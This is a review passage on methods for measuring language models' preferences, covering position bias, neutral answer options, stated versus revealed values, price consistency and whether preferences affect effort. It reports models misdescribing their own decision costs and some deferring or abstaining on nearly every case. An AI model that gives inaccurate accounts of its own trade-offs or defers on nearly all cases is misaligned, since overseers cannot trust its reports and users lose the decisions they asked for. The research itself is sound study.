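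The main measure is too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve also passes. If a model always answered "A", each option would win exactly half the time at every step, and the model would score 100%. A model would also score 100% if it preferred one option so strongly that no step on the ladder changed its choice. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest share of curves that never fall but the lowest share with a clear trend, and its average curve was notably flat. It may therefore rank first as much because it didn't respond to the improvements as because it responded consistently.

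The measure is harsh in another respect, because a single small dip makes the whole curve fail. Most curves came close to a steadily rising one (average R² of 0.93). The researchers also concede that models may not distinguish some neighbouring steps.

Two of the study's comparisons are weaker than they look. Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, by between 17 and 33 points, but lowered it for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models did worst on personal freedom and religion, which the researchers suggest reflects real disagreement in the training text, but only three of the 100 ladders were about personal freedom and one was about religion.

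None of this settles the question about the car, because Ajayi and colleagues wanted steps that differ in quality and so excluded outcomes that vary only in quantity, such as sums of money. A series of increasing dollar amounts would be a better test of what "always A" means. Only the digits change from one amount to the next, so a change in the answer is unlikely to come from the wording, and we don't need a second model to confirm that $4,500 is better than $2,000.

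### Recovered or constructed preferences

Psychologists and economists had a similar argument about people. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no ready-made preference and put one together while they answer, so the method of asking helps to shape the result. Much of the evidence came from pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. An experimenter can average the results of the two methods, but has no reason to think the average is what people really want.

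*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) treats effects such as the extra weight people give to losses as biases of known size. It removes these biases from people's answers to recover the utilities that should guide a decision, such as a choice of medical treatment. Estimating b and subtracting it from a language model's log-odds follows the same reasoning.

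In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach, which they call preference purification. They argue that it treats each person as a rational chooser with stable preferences inside a psychology that only interferes. In one of their examples, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Even a customer with perfect reasoning, memory and self-control might want the cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is there. This is not an error of reasoning, so correcting the customer's errors need not leave a single preference that holds for every display.

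Applied to language models, the criticism is strongest where it is unclear what counts as a distortion. For example, a longer description of a harbour view changes how much a model would pay for it, and no version of the description is neutral. The criticism is weakest for a model's tendency to choose the option labelled "A", which nobody would count as one of its values. Even there, D is justified only if it helps predict answers that the researcher did not use to estimate it. If one score per outcome and one constant b predict GPT-4o's choices on new pairs, in both orders and at every dollar amount inside the band, then D is a useful summary of those choices, whether or not the model has underlying rational preferences. If they don't, subtracting b gives a number that doesn't describe the model's answers to any question it was asked.

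## Changing the question format and comparing with behaviour

Averaging over option orders removes the effect of order because the researcher asked the question in every order, but it cannot remove the effect of anything she kept the same in every prompt. If all her questions about the library and the shelter force a choice between two one-line descriptions, any bias from that format stays in the average.

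If the format shifts the log-odds of choosing the library by g, averaging the log-odds over the two option orders cancels the position bias b but gives D + g instead of the preference D. More samples or more wordings in the same format measure D + g more precisely but cannot separate D from g. To learn anything about g, the researcher has to ask again in a different format. If the second format produces a shift of h, the two corrected estimates differ by g − h, and a gap larger than sampling error means that at least one of them is not D. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence that both equal D, because two formats can share a bias.

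### Adding a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues claimed, based on fitted utilities, that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) changed one feature of the questions behind this claim. Using the same 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. On a five-point scale, 1 meant a strong preference for Option A, 3 meant "No preference", and 5 meant a strong preference for Option B. A four-point version left out the midpoint.

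The study asked about every pair of countries in both orders, three times each, for a total of 330 answers per scale. Each country's score was its average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When "No preference" was available as a midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Without that option, some countries scored higher than others.

A simple position bias could not have produced that ranking. A model that always answered "Somewhat prefer Option A" would give each country 2/3 when it was Option A and 1/3 when it was Option B, for an average of 0.50. Chance could have produced part of it. If GPT-4o had chosen at random between the two middle answers, each country's average of 60 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the 11 averages would almost certainly differ. Only the size and repeatability of the differences can show that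 they are due to the countries rather than chance.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely creates the preference. In their interpretation, GPT-4o values the lives equally, but the four-point scale forces it to express a preference.

The other possibility is that "No preference" is a polite answer. A chat assistant may have learned in training not to rank people by nationality, and so choose the neutral option whenever it is offered. It could still have a weak preference. Suppose that on the five-point scale the model gives "No preference" a probability of 0.998, an answer favouring one country 0.0016 and an answer favouring the other 0.0004. It would then give 330 neutral answers in a row about half the time. If the researcher deletes the neutral option and the ratio between the remaining answers stays the same, the model will choose the favoured country 80% of the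 time.

The experiment can't separate these readings, but two small additions could. The first is to check whether the first-token probabilities of the non-neutral answers on the five-point scale lean the same way as the forced ranking. The second is to compare unequal numbers of lives. Khan and colleagues compared one life with one life, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. At that rate, the model should choose one Japanese life over five American lives even with a neutral option, while a model that values lives equally should choose the five. If it answered "No preference" again, that would no longer mean that the two sides are worth the same, and would look more like a refusal to compare.

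Balancing the order of the countries also cannot remove a tendency to choose the midpoint, because the midpoint stays in the same place when the countries are swapped, as it does when a survey scale is reversed.

The researchers note in a footnote that they reproduced the general finding that GPT-4o values lives unequally under forced choice, but that they averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted curves. The four-point result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the figure of ten to one. It does show that the inequality depends on the question format, which reordering the options would not have revealed.

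A questionnaire can also collect both kinds of answer. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the prompt for a medical judgment first asks whether the model can make a decision about the patient, then asks what it would decide if it had to. Asking both questions about the library and the shelter would show how often a forced preference comes from a model that has just declined to state one. The two answers are not independent, though, because the second follows the first in the same reply.

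### Neutral answers and choices in dilemmas

If forced choice mixes real preferences with arbitrary ones, a model that can opt out should express only the real ones, and those should predict its choices elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* tested this with 24 models and 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and justice. It compared two rankings of the values for each model.

The first ranking came from abstract questions, such as which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. Each ordered pair of values appeared in five templates, so every value took part in 150 comparisons. The second ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model had to choose an action, for instance as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each chosen action counted as a win for the values that supported it, and the researchers turned the wins into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. They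 call the first ranking "stated" and the second "revealed", although the second is also based on written answers about imaginary situations.

In some runs the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings. They measured how closely rankings matched with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

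| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Clearly higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first row reproduces an earlier protocol by Chiu and co-authors, whose abstract questions varied a good deal in wording. The later study used five templates with more uniform wording for the neutral answers, so some of the jump from 0.2 to 0.7 may come from the new wording. If the neutral options account for most of the jump, then many of the forced answers to the abstract questions were arbitrary, and the answers a model gives when it could have abstained better predict what it will choose. Researchers who have only forced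 choices would then have reason to distrust close comparisons more than lopsided ones.

The last row is harder to interpret. Models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions. At 48.2% neutral, about 78 of a value's 150 comparisons still count towards its rank, but at 95% only seven or eight do. Small versions of Mistral 3 gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left almost no choices for ranking the values. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that too few choices remained to order 16 values, and not that the model's stated values have no bearing on its decisions.

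The templates also keep the neutral options in fixed positions, with "equal" always option C and "depends" always option D, whichever value comes first. Rupprecht and colleagues found that their models favoured the last option in a list, and a model with that bias would look undecided in this experiment. The abstract questions also make "depends" a natural answer, since whether privacy should outweigh truthfulness does depend on the case.

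Another result weakly supports the middle protocol, which allowed neutral answers only on the abstract questions. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones had better-matching rankings under this protocol (correlation 0.58, p = 0.02). The other two protocols showed no such relation, so this is one small p-value out of three, and a second measure of correlation gave p = 0.11 for the same data.

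The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking in its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This rarely improved the match and often made it worse, including for all the Claude models. The models could not reliably apply a ranking averaged over five templates and both orders, even when it was in their instructions.

### A price for one thing and a comparison of two

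A preference should also not depend on whether the researcher asks about two things together or one at a time. Khan and colleagues tested this with cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Five models either rated their preference between the two versions or rated each version separately. Across 600 pairs, changing the format changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed the results on three of the six, in one case by far more than the change of format did.

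Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, made the same comparison in dollars, so consistent answers to the two kinds of question must agree on an exact number. They gave a model a short description of a person's tastes and asked either for the highest price that person would pay for one item or for the price change that would make one offer exactly as good as another.

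Suppose the model says that a traveller would pay up to $250 for room A, which costs $200, and up to $340 for room B, which costs $260. The traveller would then be $50 better off with room A and $80 better off with room B. Asked to compare the two, the model should say that room B could cost another $30 before they became equal. If U(x) is the value of item x and p is its price, an offer is worth U(x) − p, and the answer to the comparison question should be the difference between the two offers' worth. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller however much they have already spent.

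The researchers asked six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, using nine descriptions of people's tastes and making 15 calls per question, or 4,500 calls per model. They assumed no formula for how features add up to a value. Each item could have any value, so a failure to fit means that no set of values would have worked. The table shows how often the two kinds of question disagreed by more than chance would explain, how often they clearly favoured opposite offers, and how far the answers lay from the best-fitting set of values, as a share of the listed price.

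| Model | Disagreed | Favoured opposite offers | Misfit, flights | Misfit, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 44.9% |

If the models had been perfectly consistent, about 5% of the 48 comparisons would have counted as disagreements by chance. Qwen has the lowest figure, but it isn't necessarily the most consistent model. Its misfit on hotels is the largest of all, which suggests that its answers varied so much between calls that 15 calls were often too few to establish a disagreement.

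The two kinds of question usually gave the same answer about which offer was better, but different answers about how much better. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who want only the direction of a preference, but not for those who want to report a price or an exchange rate. The size of the preference was also inconsistent among pair questions alone. When the researchers went from one offer to another in two steps, the sum of the steps differed from the direct answer in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases, depending on the model.

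The question type may not explain all of this disagreement. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question and never reversed the order of a pair, so wording and order effects are part of it. Asking about each pair in both orders might reduce the disagreement. The study also had the models judge on behalf of a described person, and it collected no human answers. People are inconsistent across such questions too, as the research on bets and prices reviewed by Slovic showed, and nobody knows yet whether the models are more inconsistent.

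### Changing the circumstances

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied the standard corrections and then changed the scenario instead of the question. They estimated the marginal action likelihood for the ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, averaging over three question templates, two option orders and ten repetitions. Each scenario offers one action that keeps a moral rule and one that breaks it. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

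The researchers then rewrote the scenarios in three ways, keeping the actions the same. One version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family". They tested 22 models on the final set of 302 scenarios, with between 138 and 269 rewrites of each kind.

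In the original scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all of them broke it more often after the rewrites, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about the same size for models that had kept the rule consistently and for models that had been close to evenly split. A model that broke the rule 20% of the time would therefore typically move to about 30% and still usually keep it, while one at 45% would move to about 55% and usually break it.

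These results are averages over many scenarios. With 60 answers per scenario, sampling error alone can move the measured shift for any single scenario by up to about 9 points, so the study is much better evidence about models than about particular dilemmas.

These results don't make the original estimates wrong, since people also weigh family ties and the scale of a benefit, and it would be odd for a model to ignore them. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, answers moved in the same direction, by 12 points when the victims were family, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefits were spelled out. But the results do limit how far a corrected estimate generalizes. A probability of 0.2 for killing the gang leader applies to that description of the case. A researcher who reports it as the model's view on killing to save lives has averaged over the templates but not over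 the kinds of case.

It is less certain that the models were responding to moral reasons. Every rewrite gives an argument for breaking the rule and none for keeping it. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. Adding a sentence about the weather, or one of equal length in favour of the rule, would show whether some of the 5 to 15 points comes from saying more about one side. The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this, since a longer description of the same harbour raised its price.

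Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models and the smallest on people. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original scenarios, but its shifts in answers across scenarios correlated only moderately with people's (0.28 to 0.50). With 20 scenarios, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to tell from zero, so the evidence on this point is weak.

### Preferences inferred from decisions under uncertainty

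An alternative to asking a model what it prefers is to give it decisions and work out which preferences would explain them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical diagnoses. For each patient, a model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked for the probability p that the patient had the illness. If a false alarm costs c₁, a missed illness costs c₂ and deferring costs c₃, the expected costs are

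- diagnose the illness: (1 − p) · c₁
- rule it out: p · c₂
- defer: c₃

Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of illness, diagnosing has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.5, ruling out illness does when p is below 0.125, and deferring does in between. An observer who sees only the probabilities and the decisions can find the two cut-offs and use them to work out how bad each outcome is relative to the others. Because real decisions are noisy, the researchers fitted a random utility model to them.

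They applied it to heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They also asked each model which costs it would use, then checked how often its decisions matched the ones that a given set of costs implied:

| Model | Costs the model states | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
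| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own trade-offs badly, usually by exaggerating how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stated costs, because the researchers estimated the fitted costs from the same decisions they then used them to explain. In some settings the models also deferred on almost every patient. Any costs that put a low penalty on deferring will match those decisions, so the match doesn't show how the model weighs the two errors.

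The last column is the most relevant to corrected estimates. For this test, the researchers added the model's own earlier probability to the decision prompt and refitted the costs. This gave the model no new information about the patient, so a decision-maker with fixed costs would have made the same choices. Instead, the models deferred less, and the fitted costs changed substantially. Their decisions were more consistent in the new format than in the old one, but implied different preferences. An estimate can therefore fit the answers almost perfectly and still be specific to the prompt used to obtain it.

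Yamin and colleagues also used the fitted costs to predict what would happen when they changed the prompt, which is a stricter test than explaining decisions already made. When they told a model which costs to use, the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. When they instead gave it accurate probabilities and assumed that the model's costs would stay the same, the correlation was −0.26. Allowing the costs to change raised it to 0.75, but they could do that only after seeing the new decisions.

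They checked whether errors in the reported probabilities could explain the results. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratios in the ordinary prompt by at most 2.5%. However, if a model consistently reported probabilities higher than those it acted on, the method would attribute the difference to its costs.

### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

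People usually put more effort into something when they want the result. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models likewise put more effort into outcomes with higher fitted utilities. They asked seven language models to choose between outcomes in four areas, such as how many people of a given nationality would survive an illness, and fitted a Thurstone model like that of Mazeika and colleagues. The fitted model predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. These were new pairs in the same format, so this figure doesn't show how well the fitted utilities predict other kinds of behaviour.

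The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, or translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promise, comparing each pair in both orders.

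| Comparison | How often the first text won | Reliable effects among 28 model–task combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first figure comes from 8,400 pairs, and its confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the promised outcome is small. The result with the plea shows that the models could write better texts and that the judges could recognise them. The models were also not already at their limit when writing for the preferred outcomes, because those texts did no better than texts written for a prompt with a single generic good cause (48.6%). Neither a larger gap in utility between the two promised outcomes nor letting the models reason before writing essays increased the effect.

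A model might not believe in the sponsor, in which case the promise would give it no reason to try. Zhou and Ackerman partly answer this objection. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no outcome mentioned, so the models were reacting to what the prompt said the money was for. But they probably learned in training to avoid helping with harmful projects, and may react this way even if they don't believe in the sponsor.

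The researchers conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives, and that such apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion follows for these models and tasks, since the ranking did not act as an incentive. The second needs more support. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models, and a model that always works equally hard could still act on a preference when choosing what to do. They also did not compare the models with people. A professional translator, for example, might prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both.

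Other evidence suggests that preferences matter more for choices than for effort. Zhou and Ackerman summarise work by Slama and co-authors (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which causes they advised people to donate to and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice about donations is a choice between named options, so it resembles the original questionnaire more closely than the quality of an essay does.
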